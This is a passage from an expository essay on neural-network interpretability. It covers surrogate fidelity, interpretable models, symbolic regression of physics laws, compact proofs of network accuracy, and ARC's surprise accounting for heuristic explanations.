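A surrogate can agree with a complex model in most cases and still lose all of that model's advantage in accuracy. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases, a network does so in 930, and a surrogate agrees with the network in 950. There are only two possible diagnoses, so in each of the other 50 cases exactly one of the models is right. If the network is right in 40 of them and the surrogate in 10, the surrogate gets 930 − 40 + 10 = 900 cases right, the same as the doctors. The network's accuracy and the 95 percent agreement establish only that the surrogate is right in between 880 and 980 cases.

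The doctors' own rule of thumb could be this surrogate. Most cases are easy enough for everyone to get right, so the rule would agree with the network 95 percent of the time, but reading it would teach the doctors nothing. A more useful test would measure agreement only on the cases where the network and the doctors differ, and on those the rule of thumb would score zero.

A simplified model can disagree with the original under new conditions in ways that the first test did not show. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict which closing bracket came next in a string. They used 200,000 training strings, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. A transformer gives each earlier symbol a weight, which it calculates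 by comparing lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers often compress these lists before visualizing what a network has learned, and the team did the same, using as few as four numbers per list.

The simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. When the pattern had not occurred in training, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Anyone who had studied only the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

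A different simplification erred in the other direction, making the network look more reliable than it was. It put all the weight on the highest-ranked symbol, and it was faithful until the researchers nested the brackets more deeply than in training. On the more deeply nested brackets, the original network was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified one was right slightly more often.

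Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was lowest when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component cut agreement on these predictions to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so new conditions don't always reduce agreement. The networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

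They suggest that the gaps arise because compression keeps whatever varies most in the data used to fit it, so it may drop a feature that rarely matters there but that the network relies on elsewhere. If so, fitting on more varied data would help only in conditions that people can foresee.

### Models that are simple from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should make important decisions with a model they can read, instead of using a surrogate to explain one they can't. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong in some places, and its readers don't know which. They also have two models to worry about instead of one.

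Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are few and meaningful, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example compares a rule list with COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The rule list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from a county in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

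One reason to expect such cases is that very different models often fit the same data equally well, as the statistician Leo Breiman observed in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Researchers now define the Rashomon set as all the models in a given family whose error is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable.

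The set of models that do about equally well on a task can be very large. If a model gets 93 percent of 1,000 test cases right, chance alone makes the figure uncertain by about 1.6 points in either direction, so the test can't distinguish models that score 92, 93 and 94 percent. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) argues that when such a set is large, it is likely to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, though the search may fail.

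A readable model also lets people notice problems in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes records in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had recognised the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records learns that asthma lowers the risk, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could kill people. The paper's readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones tried, and it had a separate, visible term for asthma that a doctor could remove.

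A simple model does not explain a complex one just because it is equally accurate. Two models that each get 930 of 1,000 cases right can disagree on as many as 140 if they never make errors on the same cases. A bank that found a rule list as accurate as its network would therefore have to switch to the rule list, rather than keep using the network and show customers the list as an explanation.

Rudin's case is strong for decisions about loans and bail. It is much weaker when the inputs are pixels, sounds or words, because nobody has found a short list of rules that performs nearly as well as a neural network on them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a complex model with a simple one. If the simple model performs as well, the complex one is unnecessary, but if it performs worse, people can't use it to check the complex model's extra accuracy, which is the reason for having the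 complex model.

Some uses of surrogates avoid the dilemma because they don't involve showing that a model can be trusted. LIME's imitation of one classifier revealed that it relied on the word "Posting", which was enough to discredit the classifier, however imperfect the imitation was.

Reviewers could also use a surrogate to sort cases, accepting the network's answer where the two models agree and investigating the rest. In the medical example, they would investigate 50 cases instead of 1,000, but they would miss 60 of the network's 70 errors because the surrogate gives the same wrong answers. The other 10 errors are among the 50 disagreements. That is an error rate of 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent where the models agree, so the disagreements are a sensible place to start.

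A more ambitious reply is that people may need the complex model to find the simple one. Once they have the simple model, they can test it against observations, and it no longer matters whether it matches the network. The best examples come from physics.

### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits some data. A program starts with random formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It repeatedly alters them, swaps parts between them and favours those that are short and accurate. It then lists the best formula found at each length.

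To choose from this list, the program that Tan and colleagues used scores each formula by dividing the drop in the logarithm of the error by the number of symbols added. Suppose the best formulas with 5, 7 and 9 symbols have errors of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.04. Going from 5 symbols to 7 cuts the error eightfold, for a score of ln 8 / 2, or about 1.04. Going from 7 to 9 scores only 0.11, so the program picks the formula with 7.

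The number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, got round this by first training a neural network that learns a law's unknown functions in separate parts, so that the search can treat them one at a time. If a law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidates, a direct search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Searching for each function separately reduces that to two billion candidates.

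The researchers began with simulated particles that attracted or repelled each other according to known laws. Their network calculated a "message", a list of numbers, for each pair of particles, added up the messages that each particle received, and predicted its acceleration. The training did not require the messages to represent forces. When each message could contain up to 100 numbers and the training did not favor using fewer, the messages had almost no linear relation to the forces. When the researchers limited each message to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, the messages became nearly exact linear combinations of the forces. Symbolic regression then recovered many of the laws, but not all.

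The researchers next tried a problem with no known answer. Using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, they set out to predict the density around each clump from the masses and positions of its neighbours. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand.

In a further test, they hid the densest fifth of the clumps, repeated the whole procedure, and used the hidden clumps as new conditions.

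| | Average error on familiar clumps | Average error on the hidden clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar clumps but much more accurate on the hidden ones. It was therefore not a faithful explanation of the network, since a faithful one would have reproduced the network's mistakes. Where the two disagreed in new conditions, the formula was usually closer to the truth. The researchers could tell which to prefer because they had the right answers for the hidden clumps. Someone without those answers would have had to rely on the belief that short formulas tend to be right.

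Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues extended this work in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a network on 30 years of real positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, without supplying their masses. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and nearly correct masses, and the formula predicted the orbits far better than the network it came from. But they knew which answer to hope for, and they had built much of the physics into the network before training, through Newton's laws that force equals mass times acceleration and that every force has an equal and opposite one.

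Tan and colleagues extracted equations from a network that had learned a chaotic system from a single simulated trajectory. The network was best on that trajectory, but the equations made much smaller errors across 200 others with new starting points. The researchers also fitted formulas to a small language model's answers to arithmetic problems. For multiplying x₀ by x₁, their search selected x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), which is the right product plus a correction that is usually small. The formula summarises how the model's answers go wrong, but it probably doesn't describe the model's steps, because the model is unlikely to calculate a sine anywhere.

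The method works poorly when there are many inputs or when a network spreads one relationship across several of its parts. In the successful cases, the researchers had designed the network so that each part could learn only one thing.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of extraction on a transformer with no physics built in. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

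They then trained the network a little further to output the strength of the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its outputs. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. As a control, they used a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from these estimates all five times.

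The control shows that the search could have found the law if the network's answers had followed it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that work for predicting orbits but don't carry over to new tasks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to verify the network, because its predictions are nearly perfect but the obvious question about the physics behind them gets a nonsensical answer.

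But force may have been the wrong quantity to look for, since orbits can be predicted without it. Kepler predicted them accurately decades before Newton by fitting ellipses, without a law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each network could see. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal numbers, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a useless one.

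| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when it was given a long history of positions. It couldn't do that with only two positions, and computed the force instead. The ellipse method gave better predictions, so training a network purely for accuracy would favour that method.

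This doesn't fully vindicate the network that Vafa and colleagues tested, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, too poor to calculate distances reliably. Vafa and colleagues had also objected in advance to evidence read from a network's internals, because the network may not use a quantity that can be found there. The match with ellipses is very close, but Liu and colleagues did not alter the ellipse inside the network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly.

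Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test requires knowing what to look for, a limitation that matters more outside textbook physics. They could test for ellipses and forces because Kepler and Newton had already found them. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that searching for a whole law in one step often yields long formulas with no physical meaning for real systems. They instead build laws from smaller pieces that each have a meaning, and used this method to retrace the path from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation. In a field where no such laws are known, someone who extracts a nonsensical formula from an accurate network can't yet tell whether the network follows no simple law or whether she fitted the formula to the wrong quantity.

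## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof about it

A formula fitted to a network's outputs can match them without showing how the network produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's weights to try to work out which steps it carries out. They usually test their explanation by experiment. For example, they might switch off a part they think is unimportant and check that the answers stay the same on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. If researchers know why a network gets its answers right, they should be able to prove that it does, with less work than running it on every possible input.

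They picked a very simple task, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Anyone can check an answer at a glance, so the only difficulty is explaining the network. The team trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting points, and on average these networks got 99.92 percent of all possible inputs right.

Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. It consists of a general argument and a calculation. People write the argument once, to show that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. A computer then runs the calculation on the weights of a particular network. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so the team measured a proof's length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations.

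Two ways of proving a bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. The first is to state that the accuracy is at least zero, which is true of any network and requires no computation. The second is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes roughly 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

### Attending and copying

The network is a one-layer transformer that gives its answer at the last of the four positions. It assigns each of the four numbers a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1. Each number then raises or lowers the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

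Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets a little over three quarters of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. Copying then gives 41 the highest score. Even in a harder case, such as 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 53 percent of the attention.

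The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team switched off the part of the attention that depends on position, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The last number also affects the output directly, bypassing attention, but this effect is negligible. The model copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but this matters little because only about one sequence in 7,000 has a maximum that small.

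### Fewer cases to check

Each part of this account lets the researchers skip some of the 16.8 million sequences. For example, if order makes no difference, the network given 5, 20, 41, 7 scores 41 above a particular wrong answer exactly when a sum of four terms, one for each number, is positive. That sum lies halfway between the sums for 5, 5, 41, 7 and 20, 20, 41, 7, so if the network gets both of those sequences right, it must also get the original right. The researchers therefore need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. To allow for the small effect of order, they assume the least favourable arrangement. This is called the cubic proof because there are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, each with a few variants.

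A shorter proof has to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. According to the explanation of the network, a number well below the maximum gets little attention, whatever the last number is. The researchers therefore group all such numbers together and assume the worst. If 30 gets the most attention in the group and 3 has the most misleading effect on the scores, they allow for a number that does both, although no such number exists. They count sequences with another number too close to the maximum as errors. This leaves at most 64², or 4,096, pairs of a maximum and a last number to check. The researchers call proofs of this kind sub-cubic.

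| Proof | Average lower bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values that the account leaves for the computer to work out from the weights. Brute force treats the network as a black box, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000.

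The cubic proof cuts the work of brute force by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points, to 0.702. The network still gets 99.92 percent of sequences right, but the sub-cubic proof can't establish that its answers are correct for nearly a third of all sequences.

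The proofs save more computation over brute force as the input gets longer. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4 percent.

Testing the network on a random sample is a better way to measure its accuracy than proving a bound. Ten thousand random sequences would be enough to estimate it to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the team's sampling put it at 99.5 percent for the 20-number networks. Sampling gives strong statistical evidence rather than certainty, but a guarantee of 88.4 percent is weak for such an easy task. The proofs are more useful for testing the explanation of the network, because the researchers could not have shortened them without it.

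### Assuming the worst about everything unexplained

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what happens. Researchers usually set the part's output to zero or to its average. A proof has to cover the worst case, so Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, setting everything the explanation leaves out to whatever values would do the most damage. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 8 points over its nearest rival, and three unexplained parts can each shift the lead by up to 2 points. The lead is then at least 2, so the answer is certain to be right. With five such parts, the right answer could trail by 2, so the sequence has to be counted as an error in the proof.

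Some of these worst cases can't happen, and understanding the network better helps to exclude them. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the lead when the maximum is odd and subtracts 10 when it is even, while another part does the reverse, so the two always cancel. Taking the worst case for each part separately gives −20, which would require the maximum to be both odd and even. The averaging trick in the table moves the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case, so that such effects cancel first. The researchers knew where to apply it because they had found which parts barely changed with which inputs. The trick doubled the bound, from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

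They also compared the 151 networks with each other. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, every row of the table of attention scores would show the same rising pattern. The real tables come close. On average, their main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Where this ratio was higher, the explanation was more faithful to the network's internal steps, and the same proof method gave a better bound. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the bound rose from about 52 percent of the true accuracy at a ratio of 400 to about 60 percent at a ratio of 800. The ratio accounted for only about 41 percent of the differences in the bound between networks.

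Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and those that use the most understanding give the loosest bounds, because the researchers used their understanding to shorten the proofs, and shortening loses detail. A more faithful account gives a tighter bound at a given length, but shortening the proof still loosens the bound.

Small unexplained effects are the main obstacle to a proof. Suppose the right answer leads by 20 points, and the network has 100 unexplained parts that each raise or lower that lead by half a point at random. Most of these effects cancel, so their total will typically be around 5 points, and the network will almost never go wrong. But in the worst case they lower the lead by 50 points, so a proof that allows for that case can't guarantee the right answer.

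Multiplication makes this worse, because the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Each table consists of a simple pattern plus a small remainder, and the remainders have little effect on the scores. Gross and colleagues tried to bound that effect from the separate tables. On the measure they used, the actual remainder was about 1.8, but combining the worst cases table by table gave about 97, which made the bound on accuracy worthless. They could show that the errors stay small by multiplying the tables in full, but that was the work they were trying to avoid. They suspect that in many networks nobody will find a short reason why such errors don't build up.

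### Other tasks and rival explanations

The first networks lacked a standard component of transformers, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, in which each neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has one. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock turns 9 + 5 into 2. Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP's inputs and outputs, but confirmed what it did in between only by trying every input.

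Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles is close to an exact formula from calculus. They used this to prove an upper limit on the MLP's error for all inputs without running it on any of them. The true error was between 3 and 5 percent of the quantity being approximated, while the proven limits ranged from 48 to 70 percent. These limits are informative, since an error of 100 percent would make the approximation useless, but they are 11 to 16 times the true error. They are so loose because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but nobody has found a quick way to calculate by how much.

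A proof can also help to decide between conflicting explanations. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how networks combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks on the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. They concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as movements of a few evenly spaced points, which for four objects can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

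To turn this into a proof, they built an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. It is so symmetrical that a single check covers all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above the next best, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also get the answer right. The program that does this gives a valid lower bound on the real network's accuracy, whatever explanation it is given. A false explanation can lower the bound, but can't push it above the true accuracy.

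The new account gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. An earlier account, by Stander and colleagues, gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. They had supported it with experiments in which they altered parts of a network. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the account could not be true and got similar results, so an account could pass the experiments without being true.

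For about half the networks, the new account also gave a bound of zero. The team inspected these and found that many worked differently from the account, for example because some of the expected neurons were missing. Without the failed proofs, they might have assumed that their account covered all 100. But they warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Stander and colleagues' account includes correct observations, and someone might get a better bound from it by making less pessimistic assumptions. Turning an informal account into a proof takes judgement, and no rule determines how to do it.

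### Attempts on language models

In all these studies, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how a computer could devise the proofs for any network that has a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers at once as a combination of features from one shared list. People or language models then label the features according to the texts that activate them. The researchers worked mainly with a tiny model by current standards, which has 33 million weights and writes simple stories.

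Their proof would go through the network layer by layer, keeping a limit on how far the crosscoder's description might be from the real activity:

limit after this layer = K × limit after the previous layer + new error in this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer has K = 3 and adds 0.1 of its own, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 4.0 after four and nearly 3,000 after ten.

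Part of the new error arises because features interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers approximated each neuron's response using only its strongest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature supplies only about 30 percent of a neuron's input on average. The researchers trained other crosscoders in which it supplies 60 percent, and these described the activity almost as accurately. When they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained this way preserved about 60 percent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one. So researchers can choose explanations partly for how easy they are to use in a proof.

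This is still far from a proof about the whole model. The bounds are meaningful within a single MLP layer, but the researchers don't expect the current procedure to give a meaningful bound for the full network. They also haven't finished analysing attention or dealt with the steps that rescale activity between layers.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal methods to larger models, including GPT-2 and a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights, but proved something more modest. They examined stand-ins that researchers read in place of a layer, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of labelled features. Their proofs limit how far a stand-in can be from its layer when someone replaces words in a given sentence with synonyms. The proofs do not establish whether the model's answers are right.

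In GPT-2, the gap between stand-in and layer grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can still be interpreted. Overestimation in the proofs can't fully explain this growth, because the largest gaps the researchers could actually produce grew too. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind reduced the proven limit on the gap by about 90 percent. Even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

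Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately, using the range of activity they had observed in it, because their tools can't yet follow a set of possible inputs through a whole language model. They call a proof that covers all the layers a "vision". As of late 2026, researchers have used explanations to prove useful accuracy bounds for whole networks only when those networks were very small and did exactly defined tasks, and their proofs about language models cover single layers.

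Auditors of larger networks must also decide what to prove. Even without a specification of a good loan decision, the bank's auditor could ask for proof of a narrower property, such as that changing only the postcode never reverses a decision. The proof would cover every possible applicant, which sampling cannot do. But it would require bounding the effects of two million weights, many of which may have no role that anyone can describe.

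### Whether proofs can scale

Supporters value compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) complain that interpretability researchers have no common standard for choosing between two explanations of the same network. They compare several methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, which is the best example of choosing between explanations in this way. Gross and colleagues make a similar case. They leave open whether the method will work for large networks, but argue that wherever researchers get stuck on a proof, they have found something about the network that they don't understand.

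The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, draws a different lesson from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might affect one another, including ways that play no role in its behaviour. If one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another, a proof about the second neuron has to rule out the possibility that some other part of the network cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that no such part exists unless they find one.

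ARC argues that it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. The digits of π look random, and mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of them, but they considered a proof of this out of reach when ARC was writing. A large network may contain millions of small effects that cancel for no particular reason. If so, researchers could understand everything there is to understand about the network and still have no short proof that these effects cancel. AI systems that are better than people at finding proofs would not help if no short proof exists.

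The evidence so far fits both views. In the study of rearrangements, a more complete account raised the bound from zero to nearly 100 percent for almost half the networks, so a loose bound can be a sign of missing understanding. But in the networks that pick the largest number, the researchers understood the main steps well, and the leftover errors still made the bounds from their shortest proofs very loose. Large networks probably have far more of these errors, so ARC's view is more likely to be right for whole language models. Proofs are still useful for testing explanations of small networks or single layers.

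ARC's alternative is to assume that unexplained effects are random until someone finds a pattern in them. Its estimate for the largest-of-four networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did, but it is a best guess that a later discovery could overturn.

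## Measuring an explanation in bits when no proof is feasible

Mathematicians often make estimates the way ARC proposes, by treating whatever they can't analyse as random. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about primes with more than 400 million digits. Near e^N, where N is one billion, about one whole number in a billion is prime. A stretch of a trillion numbers there should contain about 1,000 primes, and a mathematician can be confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000. Proving this might require testing the numbers one at a time, which would take far too long.

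ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It gives the best estimate assuming a system has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and the estimate changes if someone points out more structure.

Suppose someone wants to add up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, she can treat each digit as equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so her estimate for all twenty is 90. She then works out that the digit for 101 is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, so the estimate returns to 90. When she has worked out all twenty, her estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

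Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. It would resemble a proof checker, except that a proof checker only accepts or rejects. If the arguments included a proof that the quantity lies between two limits, the estimate would have to lie between them too. The program also shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of certain sums were usually 2 too high, it should already have subtracted 2. Nobody has built a general program that does this. The researchers proved that one version of the requirement about errors leads to a calculation for which no fast method is known, even when the program only has to estimate the average product of several related random quantities.

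### Surprise accounting

A list of patterns can be long and still explain little, so ARC needed a way to score heuristic explanations. Its method, surprise accounting, asks how surprising a system's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation. It measures surprise in bits in the same way as log perplexity, so an outcome with a probability of 75 percent carries −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.415 bits. The score is

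total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation counts the features of the system that the explanation depends on and that could have been different. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains after the explanation corresponds to the looseness of the proof's bound. A proof's length and the looseness of its bound have no common unit, but both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so a longer explanation is better only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

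ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit made of three kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Eight inputs enter a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The inputs also enter a second tree of the same shape, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

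Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. If its two inputs are random, an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is 256 × 0.415, or 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

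The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top tree has a partner in the bottom tree. In the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, so the two wires always carry opposite values. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The explanation still treats the choice between AND and OR as random, so each layer of gates halves the correlation between partners on average, from −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the final gate. Both halves are therefore FALSE together slightly less often than if they were independent, and the probability of TRUE rises from 75 to 78.125 percent. That leaves 91.17 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.17.

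Finally, wherever the top tree has an AND gate, the bottom tree has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits, which brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

| Patterns noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
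| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof. It uses De Morgan's law, which states that "not both a and b" means the same as "not a, or not b". So if an AND gate and its partner OR gate receive opposite inputs, their outputs are also opposite. This holds at every layer, so the two trees always have opposite outputs. One of those outputs must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. A person can verify this by checking 15 pairs of wires, 7 pairs of gates and the final gate, instead of running the circuit 256 times.

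The earlier explanations make the result less surprising but don't prove it. In other systems, the best explanation may never become a proof. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. If the circuit had computed such a function, ARC wouldn't expect anyone to do better than treating its output as random, and the result would still be surprising.

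This circuit probably has no shorter explanation, because of how its designer, Jacob Hilton, made it. He chose the top tree at random, then copied it and reversed it using De Morgan's law. This fixed 23 binary features, or 23 bits, which is exactly the length of the explanation. In general, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total bits with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

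Finding the explanation automatically could be harder than the example suggests. Including the pattern of NOT gates added 15 bits and removed 15.08, so it hardly improved the score, although the proof depends on it. If the score had covered only 200 of the 256 inputs, the same pattern would have removed about 12 bits, and the total would have risen. A program that kept only patterns that immediately lowered the total would then have discarded most of the proof.

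### Minimum description length

Statisticians have long used a similar sum, called minimum description length, to choose between models of a dataset. They add the length of the model to the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from the model, and prefer the model with the smallest total.

The bank's postcode rule and its 3,000 exceptions took about 52,000 bits. The decision tree that added a question about debts matched 98 percent of the network's decisions, so on 100,000 applications it would leave 2,000 exceptions. Those exceptions take 34,000 bits, and the extra question takes a few dozen at most. By this standard the tree is clearly better. A further question that corrected only one decision would have to take fewer than 17 bits to be worth adding.

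Surprise accounting measures something different from minimum description length. The shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes only a few bits but doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates produces them. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given, and its 23 bits describe the features of the circuit that account for the result.

Both methods can favour a plain list, for example when a network has memorised unrelated catalogue numbers. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

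### Short descriptions of activity and of weights

Many researchers who study the insides of networks already look for short descriptions, though they rarely count all the bits. They often describe a layer's activity with the sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, using a few features from a long list called a dictionary. Suppose the layer has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 12,300 bits. If 50 features from a dictionary of 16,384 are active, naming each one takes 14 bits and giving its strength might take another 8, so the description takes 1,100 bits. The reader also needs the dictionary, but it is the same for every text.

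These descriptions leave a lot out. When researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as it would have after 10 percent of its training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, but they see a deeper problem, which is that a dictionary describes the results of a network's calculations without explaining the weights that carry them out.

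They therefore split the weights themselves into parts. Each part is a very simple table of weights that responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output. The parts add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs for each word. Training rewards using as few parts as possible on each text and penalises parts needed on many different texts, since these may serve several unrelated functions.

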